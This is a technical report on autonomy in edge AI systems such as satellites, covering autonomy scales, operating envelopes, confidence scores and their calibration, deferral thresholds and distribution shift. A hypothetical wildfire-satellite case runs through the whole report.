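# Autonomy and control in edge AI: self-assessed confidence, deferral and set limits

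## What an edge system is and what acting alone means

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on the device that uses its results, such as a satellite, rover, aircraft or car, instead of in a distant data centre. Such a system is called an edge system, and its operators are the people who supervise it and can change its instructions. Operators often cannot answer before the device has to act, so they must settle in advance which decisions it may make alone, the lowest acceptable chance that its judgement is right, and what it does when the chance is lower and no operator answers.

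### Delay, gaps and bandwidth

The NASA briefing *Autonomous Systems* (Fong, 2018) gives the basic reason for deciding on board: decisions may be needed faster than communication allows, because of signal delay, limited bandwidth or brief communication windows.

Delay comes mostly from distance. A radio signal takes about 3 minutes to reach Mars when the planet is nearest and about 22 when it is farthest, so a question and its answer take between 6 and 44 minutes. A signal reaches geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, in 0.12 seconds, so most of the delay there comes from the person who reads the message and decides what to do. Even a short delay matters for a car, because at 30 metres per second it travels three metres during a message's 0.1-second round trip.

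Gaps in contact can last much longer than any delay. The European standard *Space segment operability* (ECSS, 2025) requires a spacecraft to continue normal operations without ground contact for a period that each mission sets. For deep-space missions, this is typically ten days plus the length of the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun is near the line between the spacecraft and Earth and disrupts the radio link.

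Limited bandwidth can force a satellite to select images on board. Suppose it photographs the ground at 10,000 by 10,000 pixels in four colour bands, with 12 bits for each value. One uncompressed image is 4.8 gigabits, which takes 48 seconds to send over a link of 100 megabits per second. A ground station that has the satellite in view for eight minutes can therefore receive ten images, far fewer than the camera can take in an orbit.

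Satellites already do some of this choosing. *On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes flight demonstrations in which onboard software screened out cloudy images and ranked the rest for transmission. Wang rated the communication burden and response time of single-satellite onboard AI as low, and those of AI on the ground as very high. However, Wang also rated the pressure that onboard AI puts on the satellite's computing power and energy as very high. Radiation, which is rarely a problem in data centres, can also flip bits in memory and corrupt results without any visible failure, so a strange output may come from the hardware rather than the scene below.

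### A possible wildfire

In a hypothetical case, a satellite in low orbit carries an infrared camera and a model that detects fires. The model detects a hot patch in a forest 40 minutes before the next ground contact. The satellite can re-point its camera for a closer image, send an alert to a fire service, or wait for its operators. The alert would travel over a slow, one-way relay link that can carry only a few words.

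Re-pointing uses battery charge and displaces images that a customer has ordered. A false alert sends a crew to a hillside with no fire. Waiting for the contact may give a real fire 40 minutes to spread. It also rules out a closer look, because the satellite moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second and the forest drops out of view within minutes.

### Automation and autonomy, commands and limits

Engineers call a satellite automated if it follows fixed steps, such as photographing listed places at listed times. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), written to advise the Pentagon, reserves "autonomy" for systems that can compose different courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal. On this view, autonomy begins when someone delegates a decision, always within boundaries. The board added that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes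 preferred the term "autonomous capabilities."

Autonomy is also distinct from AI, as Fong stressed. If the fire model only labels images for people to read later, the satellite uses AI but makes no decisions. The satellite would have some autonomy, perhaps without any machine learning, if a simple temperature rule triggered it to choose between three responses based on battery charge, cloud cover and the day's schedule.

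Operators can control such a machine by command, choosing each action it performs. An action scheduled onboard for later is still a command, so the camera will turn to its target even if smoke has covered it in the meantime. Operators can instead set limits in advance. They write an envelope, the set of conditions and actions within which the system may act alone, and the machine chooses what to do inside it. For the satellite, the envelope might allow turns of up to 30 degrees, no more than twice an orbit, while the battery is above 60 per cent. Operators then do most of their work before the event, and they also make most of their mistakes then, because the machine will not observe a limit they did not think to write.

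Control by limits can still be strong. ECSS requires that ground control be able to switch each autonomous function on or off separately. In normal modes, a function that ground control has switched off must stay off until ground control restores it. Ground control must also be able to read every parameter that an autonomous function uses, including thresholds.

In this report, an envelope is what a system is permitted to do. The Defense Science Board used the word differently. It wrote of an "envelope of competence", the range in which a system works reliably, and asked that people be able to tell when a system has left it. The two envelopes match only if the operators have judged the system's competence correctly.

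### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale, which has ten levels, comes from work on underwater vehicles. Later writers took it from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people and computers might share control of remote manipulators and sensors. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reprinted a version that the American Bureau of Shipping had adapted for ships. The table condenses that version and applies it to the satellite.

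| Level | What the computer does | The wildfire satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Operators study the images and point the camera |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | Lists re-pointing, alerting and waiting |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Drops waiting from the list |
| 4 | Suggests one | Proposes re-pointing |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Re-points after a yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Re-points unless a no arrives within two minutes |
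| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Re-points and reports at the next contact |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | Keeps a record for operators who request it |
| 9 | Informs the person only if it so decides | Reports the cases that its software selects |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Re-points and accepts no instructions |

A shorter scale has only three positions. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts unless somebody stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without approval or a chance to veto. People use these terms loosely, however. The shipping bureau's version puts both the veto window of level 6 and the act-then-inform of level 7 under "human in the loop", where many engineers would say "on". It is therefore useful to check whether a system with any such label acts when nobody responds, as it does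 at level 6 but not at level 5.

That difference matters a great deal for an edge system. If the satellite operates at level 6 with a two-minute veto window and a 40-minute contact gap, nobody can use the veto, so the satellite is in practice at level 7, even if it is documented as level 6. Level 5 has the opposite problem. Approval cannot arrive while the forest is in view, so the satellite never takes the closer image. A system's level therefore has to be assessed together with its communication link.

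ECSS grades how autonomously a spacecraft carries out its normal operations. At level E1 the ground controls the mission in real time, and the craft can do little alone beyond protecting itself. At E2 it runs a plan that the ground wrote and loaded in advance. At E3 it can also adapt to events on board by starting a stored procedure. At E4 it works towards goals and re-plans its own mission. An E2 satellite would photograph the forest only if the plan included it. An E3 satellite could respond to the hot patch with a prepared sequence, and an E4 satellite would re-plan the rest of its day's observations around the fire.

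The ECSS and Defense Science Board definitions classify an E2 spacecraft differently. ECSS defines onboard autonomy as the ability to manage operations without the ground for a given period, which an E2 craft can do. Under the Defense Science Board's definition, the same craft is automated rather than autonomous, because it does not select its own actions. An E3 craft could fall into either category, since a stored procedure may contain many branches or none. Calling a spacecraft "autonomous" can therefore mean either that it carries out a list of operations unattended for ten days or that it writes the list itself.

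### What a single level hides

All these ladders assign one number to a machine that does several jobs. Sheridan, after whom the ten-level ladder is named, proposed with Parasuraman and Wickens that designers instead consider four classes of function separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

The certification company Bureau Veritas built a scale for ships on the same four functions, and the National Academies reprinted that scale too. At its middle degree, "human delegated", the system gathers the data, analyses them and initiates the action, but a person has the authority to decide. At the top two degrees, the system is responsible for all four functions, and the only difference is whether the ship keeps people informed. A British code of practice for shipping notes that different functions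 aboard one vessel may be at different levels.

The satellite may have a different level of autonomy for each function. It may search every image for fires with no person involved, which is close to the highest level for sensing and analysis. It may re-point its camera within set limits, and it may need a person's explicit approval to send an alert. An average of the three levels would not describe any of these functions accurately, and a regulator who heard "level 7" would not know which function it referred to. ECSS partly separates functions by grading data storage on its own scale, with D1 for craft that store only essential data and D2 for those that store everything.

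Autonomy can also be measured without a ladder. Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, defined the level of autonomy as the measure of the set of goals a system achieves multiplied by the measure of the set of uncertainties it can handle, with less outside help counting as more autonomy. Unlike the ladders, this definition accounts for how much easier it is to act alone in an empty, predictable place. But because it gives a single number, a machine with ten goals and two sources of uncertainty scores the same as one with two goals and ten sources, though few operators would supervise them in the same way.

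### Confidence in what?

An edge system that may act alone needs a way to decide when to do so. It usually relies on a confidence score, a number it computes to estimate how likely its prediction or plan is to be right. The system acts without asking when the score is above a threshold and defers when it is below, meaning that it hands the decision to a person or a larger model. The phrase "the system is 90 per cent confident" is ambiguous because the 90 per cent could apply to at least three things.

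The satellite first predicts that the hot patch is a fire. It then plans to turn its camera now, expecting to get a usable image before the forest leaves its view, with no cloud in the way and enough charge left for the next orbit. Suppose the score for the fire is 0.9, and the chance that the plan works, given a fire, is 0.7. If both numbers are accurate, its chance of getting a good image of a real fire is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The prediction alone would meet a threshold of 0.8, but the combined chance would not.

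The third candidate is the goal itself. The satellite may be right about the fire and the turn and still do something its operators did not want, because it gave up images of a flooded town to photograph the fire. Later images will show whether there was a fire, and a log of past turns will show how often they succeed, but only people can decide whether the fire should have come before the flood. Fong likewise lists perception, mission planning and the negotiation of goals with people as separate functions of an autonomous system.

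Many systems report none of the three. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) ask designers, among other things, how a system handles inputs of differing certainty and how it reports confidence in its output. They observe that the techniques for doing this exist but are routinely absent from AI systems. If a component reports "fire" without a confidence value, the software or person receiving the report can't tell from it whether the component detected a faint smudge or a blazing ridge.

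### Once round the loop

The satellite could have a confidence threshold of 0.80 for re-pointing, which uses few resources, and one of 0.95 for the alert, which sends people into the hills. The model scores the hot patch at 0.92, which is high enough for re-pointing but not for the alert.

The system then checks the score against a second frame, taken a moment later, which gives 0.90. ECSS forbids fault-detection software to react to a single sample of a reading. It wrote the rule for failing equipment, but the same reasoning applies to a fire detector. If two frames agree, a flipped bit or a speck of noise is unlikely to have caused the score, but a lasting lookalike still could have, because it would appear in both. Long before the flight, engineers also test whether scores near 0.9 are right about nine times in ten.

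Both scores are above the lower threshold but below the higher one, so the satellite chooses to re-point the camera and withholds the alert. Before the camera moves, a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component, compares the action with the envelope. The turn is 22 degrees, the battery is at 71 per cent and this is the first turn of the orbit, so the monitor allows it. If the battery had been at 55 per cent, the monitor would have blocked the turn, however high the score. ECSS similarly requires the functions that detect failures to be independent of those that do the normal work.

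The closer image raises the score to 0.93, still too low for an alert, and no operator can be reached. The satellite therefore uses its fallback, the behaviour planned for when it does not act on its own judgement and gets no answer. It returns the camera to its schedule, stores the images and puts them first in the queue for the next contact. This fallback is much milder than safe mode, in which a spacecraft with a serious failure protects itself and keeps a link open for rescue.

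The review begins forty minutes after the first detection. ECSS requires a spacecraft to report every operationally significant autonomous action to the ground, and The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* likewise calls for a record that commanders can audit once contact returns. The operators open the images and find a steady gas flare at a drilling site among the trees. They send no alert, add the site to the satellite's list of known heat sources, and leave both thresholds unchanged.

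## Producing a confidence score and calibrating it

The satellite's choice between re-pointing its camera and sending an alert depended only on the fire model's score of 0.92. Software can produce such a score in several ways, which require very different amounts of computation, but none of them guarantees that 92 of every 100 images with that score contain a fire. Engineers therefore compare the scores with the correct labels on test images, and often adjust the scores, before setting any thresholds.

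### Scores from a single network

An image classifier computes a raw value, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. With logits of 3.0 for "fire" and 0.5 for "no fire", the fire class gets 0.92. The largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability, is the confidence score that takes the least extra computation, because the network already produces it. This score is often too high because training pushes it towards one on the training images, and a network that has fitted those images almost perfectly tends to be overconfident on new ones.

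A network that estimates a quantity, such as the width of a fire front, has no classes to compare, but its designers can add a second output that predicts the variance. In training, the penalty for each example is the squared error divided by twice the variance, plus half the logarithm of the variance. The first term penalises a small variance when the prediction is far off, and the second penalises a large variance on every example. If the network predicts a width of 300 metres with a standard deviation of 50 metres, and its errors follow a bell curve, the true width has about a 95 per cent chance of lying within 100 metres of the prediction. The software can use that probability as its confidence score. The extra output needs only a few more weights and almost no extra time or energy.

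### Ensembles, dropout and early exits

Several networks together can give a better confidence score than one. In a deep ensemble, engineers train copies of a network from different random starting weights and average their softmax outputs. The copies tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere, which lowers the top class's average probability. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) rates ensembles as more reliable than the maximum softmax probability but computationally intensive, since each member needs full training.

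Dropout sampling saves storage because it needs only one network. The device runs the network several times on the same image, switching off a different random set of units each time, and averages the results. Five runs take about five times as much time and energy as one.

A third design adds output layers, called early exits, part-way through the network. Averaging their outputs gives an ensemble from a single run. Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) compared these methods with their own variant, *QUTE*, on a microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of storage, 64 kilobytes of working memory and a typical power draw of 25 milliwatts. QUTE has several small output blocks at the end of the network. It uses early exits to shape these blocks during training, then removes the exits. The table gives the results for a model that recognises ten spoken words. The energy figures are estimated by multiplying the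 time by the chip's typical power.

| Method | Program size (KB) | Time per prediction (ms) | Energy (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax only | 84.8 | 160.7 | 4.0 |
| Ensemble of two networks | 111.3 | 321.2 | 8.0 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 157.7 | 376.3 | 9.4 |
| QUTE | 93.0 | 173.1 | 4.3 |

For a ten-class image model, memory mattered more than time. The ensemble of two exceeded the chip's storage by 1.9 kilobytes and the early-exit ensemble by 270 kilobytes. QUTE fitted and ran in 298 milliseconds, compared with 291 for the plain network. The overhead of early exits depends heavily on the layers that designers add to them. On a larger chip, early exits increased the image model's running time by 13 per cent but more than doubled the speech model's.

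Ghanathe and Wilton did not time dropout sampling, because it needs a special module that they considered impractical on such chips. They did test its predictions elsewhere, and it lowered accuracy on the smallest models, which have few units to spare.

Early exits can also save time. If the score at the first exit is already high enough, the processor can skip the remaining layers.

### Early stopping between models

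A satellite can apply the same idea to a series of models. *EARTHSIGHT* (Erol, Lee and Mahajan, 2025) describes software that decides which images a satellite should transmit first. A customer's request is a logical formula, such as "cloud-free and contains fire", and a small model called a filter tests each condition. Before the pass, the ground station sends the satellite an estimate of how likely each filter is to return "yes".

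EarthSight's confidence score is the chance that the image satisfies the formula, given the results of the filters run so far. For conditions joined by "and", the score is the product of the chances that each remaining filter returns "yes", and it drops to zero once any filter returns "no". The satellite keeps running filters while the score lies between a lower and an upper limit. To choose the next filter, it multiplies each filter's chance of returning "no" by its true positive rate and by the number of alternatives in the formula that contain it, then divides by its running time.

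Suppose half the images over a region are cloud-free and a fifth contain fire. The score starts at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the cloud filter takes one second and has a true positive rate of 0.95, its value is 0.5 × 0.95 / 1 = 0.48. A three-second fire filter with a true positive rate of 0.90 has a value of 0.8 × 0.90 / 3 = 0.24. The satellite therefore checks for cloud first, and if it finds any, the score falls to zero and the fire filter does not run.

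On Google's Coral chip, which draws about 2 watts, Erol and colleagues cut the mean time to prioritise an image from 7.82 seconds to 5.86. Letting related models share their early layers cut it further, to 4.15 seconds, which uses about 8 joules per image. In a simulation of 153 satellites, the power needed for computing fell from 28 per cent of the power generated to 9 per cent. On a faster Nvidia processor, it fell from 172 per cent, more than the satellite could supply, to 61 per cent.

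The upper limit drops when the battery is below its target, so the satellite accepts images sooner. With this adjustment, the mean delay for important images in the simulation was 8 per cent shorter than with the best fixed limit that Erol and colleagues tried, and 32 per cent shorter than with a fixed limit of 0.5. The adjustment is thus most useful to operators who do not know the best fixed value in advance.

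EarthSight's score is only roughly a probability. It treats a completed filter's result as certain, so the filter's known error rate affects the order of the tests but never lowers the score. It also multiplies the conditions' probabilities as if they were independent, though smoke from a fire may well trigger the cloud filter. These faults do limited harm because EarthSight discards no images and only reorders the queue. They would matter more if the same score triggered an alert.

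### Scores from language models

A language model generates text in pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each one. Averaging these probabilities over an answer gives a confidence score without running the model again, but many devices do not give applications access to it. An application can instead ask the model to write a confidence score from 0 to 100 beside its answer, which takes a few more tokens. It can also feed the answer back to the model and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False", which takes one more short run.

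The method that uses the most energy is to generate several answers to the same question and measure how many agree. It needs no extra storage for weights, but five answers use about five times the energy of one. Generating them in parallel reduces the delay. All these methods need a large device. A model with three billion parameters occupies about 1.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, nearly 6,000 times the storage of the microcontroller above.

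### MEDOS, a score built by experts

A confidence score can come from expert knowledge instead of machine learning. *The Module for Event Driven Operations on Spacecraft (MEDOS)*, by Barrie, Bengtson and colleagues, describes an event detector for NASA's Magnetospheric Multiscale mission, which uses four spacecraft to study how the magnetic fields of the Sun and Earth connect. MEDOS converts raw readings into quantities that scientists use, such as the density of the plasma around the craft. It then compares each quantity with curves that experts have drawn from published values and experience. Each curve, called a fuzzy membership function, gives a number between 0 and 1 for how well the quantity fits an event.

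MEDOS identifies which region of space the craft is in from three quantities: plasma density, and the energy and width of the peak in the electron readings. For each quantity, it scales the memberships of the candidate regions so that they add up to one. It then multiplies each region's values together and scales the products to add up to one. With only density and peak energy, for example, if density gives 0.8 for region A and 0.2 for region B, and peak energy gives 0.6 and 0.4, the products are 0.48 and 0.08, and region A's score is 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.86. MEDOS reports a new region only after that region has had the highest score for five readings in a row, which takes 22.5 seconds.

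Multiplying the memberships treats the three quantities as independent evidence, but all three come from the same instrument, so one fault could shift them together and make the score too high. A single membership of zero also rules a region out, however well the other readings fit. Experts can avoid that by drawing curves that never reach zero.

Barrie and colleagues replayed six months of flight data through MEDOS and compared its detections with the logs of scientists on the ground. MEDOS found the magnetopause, the outer boundary of Earth's magnetic field, within two minutes of the logged time on all 78 passes that had a log entry. For the bow shock, where the solar wind slows abruptly, it did so on 96 per cent of 52 passes. The comparison left out passes with no logged crossing, so it gives little information about false alarms. They also did not check whether events given a confidence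 score of 0.8 were real 80 per cent of the time.

They gave no figures for memory, time or energy either. However, MEDOS ran on a ground copy of the spacecraft's computer, an old fault-tolerant design, and the computation MEDOS needs grows only linearly with the number of candidate events.

*The Module for Event Driven Operations on Spacecraft (MEDOS) – Initial Flight Results* (2025) describes the same team's later flight test, in March 2025. The task was to detect the radiation belts, where some instruments must switch off their high voltage. One instrument on the mission switches off at a fixed position in Earth's magnetic field, although the particle count there can range from 0 to 1,000 depending on the day. MEDOS used the count itself. The operators chose a cautious setting for two orbits, which triggered at a count of about 15, and a risk-tolerant setting for a third, which triggered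 at about 150. As intended, the tolerant setting ignored the weaker of the third orbit's two belt passes.

The belts had expanded in the weeks since the ground team planned its commands, and the plan missed one of the passes. According to NASA's *New Onboard Capability to Enable Autonomous Spacecraft Operations*, MEDOS detected that pass and raised a flag to disable the high voltage. The test covered only three orbits, but it showed that an expert-built score can work on old flight hardware without training data.

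### Measuring calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 90 per cent of the cases scored 0.9 are right. A useful score must also be sharp, meaning that its values spread towards zero and one instead of clustering around the average. A fire detector that is right on 74.5 per cent of images and scores every image 0.745 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help in choosing which images to act on. For a predicted variance, sharpness means narrow ranges.

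The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The engineer groups test cases by confidence score, often into ten ranges of equal width, and finds the gap between mean score and accuracy in each group. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 wildfire test images in three groups.

| Images | Mean score | Accuracy | Gap | Share of images × gap |
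|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The ECE of 0.055 is an average, and the gap is largest in the top group. If the threshold is 0.90 and all 400 images in that group exceed it, the system acts alone only on those images. Their scores imply 20 errors, but the system makes 60. The well-calibrated scores are in the bottom group, where a person would check the answer anyway. Engineers should therefore look at the gap above the threshold as well as the average.

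ECE has other weaknesses, several of which Ghanathe and Wilton list. Its value depends on the number of groups and their boundaries. Because networks give most cases high scores, one or two groups can determine nearly all of that value. ECE also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) uses a variant, adaptive calibration error, that puts the same number of cases in each group.

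Proper scoring rules avoid some of these problems. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each prediction, and it is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the score equals the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q and the system reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q, so reporting a score above or below q raises the expected penalty.

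Negative log-likelihood is another proper rule. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. When confidence in a wrong answer rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the log penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, whereas the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98.

Proper rules also reward sharpness. If every image in the table has exactly its group's mean score, the Brier score is 0.184. Giving all 1,000 images the same score of 0.745 would cut the ECE from 0.055 to zero but raise the Brier score to 0.190. Similarly, in Ghanathe and Wilton's speech model, the ensemble of two had a better Brier score and log-likelihood than the single network but a worse ECE (0.034 against 0.026), so an engineer who looked only at ECE would have rejected the ensemble.

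### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects miscalibrated scores with a single number, T. The engineer runs the network on labelled images it was not trained on and saves the logits. Dividing every logit by T and applying softmax again gives new scores. Raising T makes the scores less extreme, and a T of one leaves them unchanged. The engineer tries many values, keeps the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood or the lowest ECE, and checks it on a separate set of images. The device then stores T and does one extra division per logit, which adds almost no time or energy use.

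With two classes, the logit difference can be calculated from the score. A score of 0.95 gives ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. Dividing by T = 1.7 gives 1.73, which converts back to a score of 0.85, the accuracy of the top group in the table. The same T lowers 0.80 to 0.69 and 0.60 to 0.56. The ECE falls from 0.055 to 0.029. The remaining error is underconfidence in the lower two groups, because no single T can fit all three.

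The threshold has to change too. After scaling, the top group's scores are around 0.85, so a threshold of 0.90 would stop the system from acting alone on nearly all of the 400 images. If the operators lower it to 0.80, the system acts on roughly the same images as before and makes the same 60 errors. Scaling does not make the answers more accurate, but it lets the operators see that they are accepting an error rate of about 15 per cent and decide whether that is tolerable.

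Scaling keeps the images in the same order because dividing every logit difference by the same positive number leaves the larger differences larger, and a larger difference always converts to a higher score. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proved that if a correction always rises with the original score, any set of cases selected by a threshold after the correction could have been selected by some threshold before it.

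This proof covers corrections to a single score per case. With three or more classes, temperature scaling never changes which class comes top for an image, but it can change how images rank by confidence. For example, an image with logits of 2, 0 and −10 has a top score of 0.88, and one with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has a top score of 0.91. At T = 2 these scores become 0.73 and 0.69, because scaling raises the scores of both other classes in the second image but mainly one in the first. Engineers who use many classes should therefore recheck the ranking after scaling.

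Temperature scaling also cannot move a two-way score across 0.5. If a model always reports more than 0.5 and is right less than half the time, no T can calibrate it. Shen found this problem in eight of 22 pairings of a small language model with a test. Platt scaling solves the problem by adding an offset to the scaled logit. For Gemma3-1B on school science questions, the ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling.

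### Error against coverage

An error-coverage curve plots the system's error rate on the cases it decides alone against coverage, the share of all cases that it decides alone. To draw the curve, the engineer sorts the test cases from highest score to lowest and moves the threshold down the list. The system decides the cases above the threshold. In the wildfire example, the error rate is 15 per cent at 40 per cent coverage. Adding the middle group gives 135 errors in 700 images, or 19 per cent. At full coverage the error rate is 25.5 per cent.

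The curve depends only on the order of the cases. A common summary of that order is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUROC for the three groups of wildfire images is 0.65.

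Confidence scores can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If a detector gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, a threshold of 0.985 removes every error, but the scores are badly miscalibrated if the detector makes many errors. The corrected Gemma3-1B has the opposite problem. Its ECE is only 0.030, but its AUROC is 0.52, so its scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Since it is right on about a quarter of the questions, its scores show little more than that any given answer is probably wrong.

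Engineers can often fix calibration by using a few hundred labelled cases to adjust one or two numbers, as long as the cases in use resemble the test cases. Fixing poor ranking usually requires a better model or a different kind of score. Even a well-calibrated model can produce many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it outputs, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) observes.

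### What compression does to the scores

Engineers usually compress a model before they put it on a small device. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory fourfold, as *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) notes. Pruning removes weights, units or whole layers. Developers mostly check that the compressed model is still as accurate, but compression can change its confidence scores without changing its accuracy.

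The largest study of quantisation here found that it can improve or worsen calibration. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 methods to ten models that match images with text, using simulated quantisation. Calibration improved in nearly 40 per cent of the 8-bit runs. It often improved for models trained on carefully selected data, perhaps because the noise from quantisation made them less overconfident. ECE rose by 49 per cent for models trained on noisy web data, and by 98 per cent when the researchers quantised the text half of a model without further training.

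Most of this damage was repairable. When Bouguerra and colleagues retuned one scale parameter, a form of temperature scaling, the average ECE of the fully quantised models fell to 1.1 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent for the original models. The comparison favours the quantised models because the originals were not retuned, but the result suggests that compression mainly rescales the scores.

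There is less evidence on how quantisation affects ranking. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran Llama-3-8B on the same 3,000 questions at about 5 bits and at 16 bits. The AUROC of its token probabilities changed by no more than 0.04 in any of four subjects, and the order of the subjects stayed the same. The study compared only two precisions of one model, so the result may not hold for the 4-bit or smaller formats that many devices need.

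If quantisation swaps a model's top two answers, rescaling with a temperature cannot restore their order. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) states that this swap happens exactly when the runner-up's logit gains on the leader's by more than the original gap between them. Answers with close logits are therefore the easiest to swap, and these are often the cases that a threshold should send to a person.

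Pruning seems to have a similar effect. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) reports that pruning a collision-warning model narrowed the range of its scores well before it degraded their ranking. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.236 to 0.064, and a newly chosen threshold recovered most of the apparent loss in performance. Without that step, a car could miss warnings because the model's scores no longer reached the old threshold. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) found that removing attention layers from Mistral and Llama language models could also worsen calibration, which sometimes changed much more than accuracy did.

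Engineers should fit the temperature and set the thresholds on the compressed model that will run on the device, and repeat both steps whenever they compress it again.

### How well small language models judge their own answers

A small language model's stated confidence is close to useless. Shen tested eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a laptop, using science questions and questions built around common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Larger models were better calibrated, but only because they were right more often. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, so the best model separated correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as the mediocre fire detector in the worked example.

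In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) found the same pattern in the model of about three billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 per cent, though it was right less than a third of the time. Its ECE was 0.70 and its AUROC 0.47. Users could not have spotted the errors from the style of the answers either, since a classifier using 15 visible features, such as length and hedging, reached an AUROC of only 0.55.

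Scores taken from inside the model are more reliable than the confidence it states in words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, and that the spread of their token probabilities is substantially better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking a model to label its own answer true or false can also help. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), this gave the small model Phi-2 an expected calibration error (ECE) of between 0.064 and 0.080 on science questions, compared with 0.134 using average token probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, however, the ECE stayed above 0.3.

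Agreement among repeated answers worked best on Apple's model. With five answers per question, Pandey and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.75 on factual questions and 0.79 on arithmetic problems. When the app withheld answers that disagreed too much, accuracy on the remaining factual questions rose from 43 to 83 per cent, but the app answered only 28 per cent of the questions and the method used more energy. That test used only 103 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

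Developers can also train a model to state better-calibrated confidence scores. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts a proper scoring rule to the tokens in which a model writes its confidence, so that training rewards the score closest to the true chance of being right. This moves the extra computation from the device to the training run.

Shen's results suggest that stated confidence can support only limited autonomy today. Shen looked for confidence thresholds that would keep the error rate below 20 per cent, allowing for chance in a sample of 200 questions. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had one. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, could answer almost all of the science questions alone, but only 44 per cent of those about misconceptions, and 14 per cent of those answers were wrong. No combination met a limit of 10 per cent, partly because 200 questions are too few to prove such a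 low rate.

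## When the confidence score misleads

A confidence threshold fitted on test images works only while the images in use resemble them. When the two differ, which engineers call a distribution shift, a model can give a wrong answer a score of 0.99. Some systems therefore also check whether the input looks familiar, or whether the answer fits something already known. Those checks can fail too. In satellite collision avoidance, the usual score can indicate a lower risk as the data get worse.

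### Why unfamiliar input can score highly

Softmax divides all the probability between "fire" and "no fire", leaving none for "unlike anything in the training images". The network's last layer computes each logit by multiplying the image's features, the numbers that earlier layers extract from it, by fixed weights and adding the results.

Suppose sunlight glints off a solar farm, and its features are three times as large as those of the hot patch that scored 0.92. If the layer adds no constant, the logit difference triples from 2.5 to 7.5, and the score rises to 0.9994. The glint scores higher than most real fires because its features lie further in the direction the network associates with fire. Temperature scaling with T = 1.7 would lower the score only to 0.988. Adding a second output that predicts the network's error does not solve the problem either, because the network learned the usual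 size of its errors from familiar images.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

One kind of detector measures distance in feature space. Engineers run the training images through the network and store the average and spread of the features for each class. The software then calculates how many standard deviations a new image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for correlations between features. If an image has two uncorrelated features, each three standard deviations from the average, its distance is √(3² + 3²) = 4.2. If familiar images follow a bell curve, only 1 per cent of them lie beyond 3.03, so the satellite would flag this image. The method needs little storage and almost no extra time.

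However, training preserves the features that separate fire from no fire and weakens others. The gas flare that the satellite misclassified in the earlier example was small, hot and surrounded by trees, so its features may lie near the middle of the "fire" class even if no training image contained a flare.

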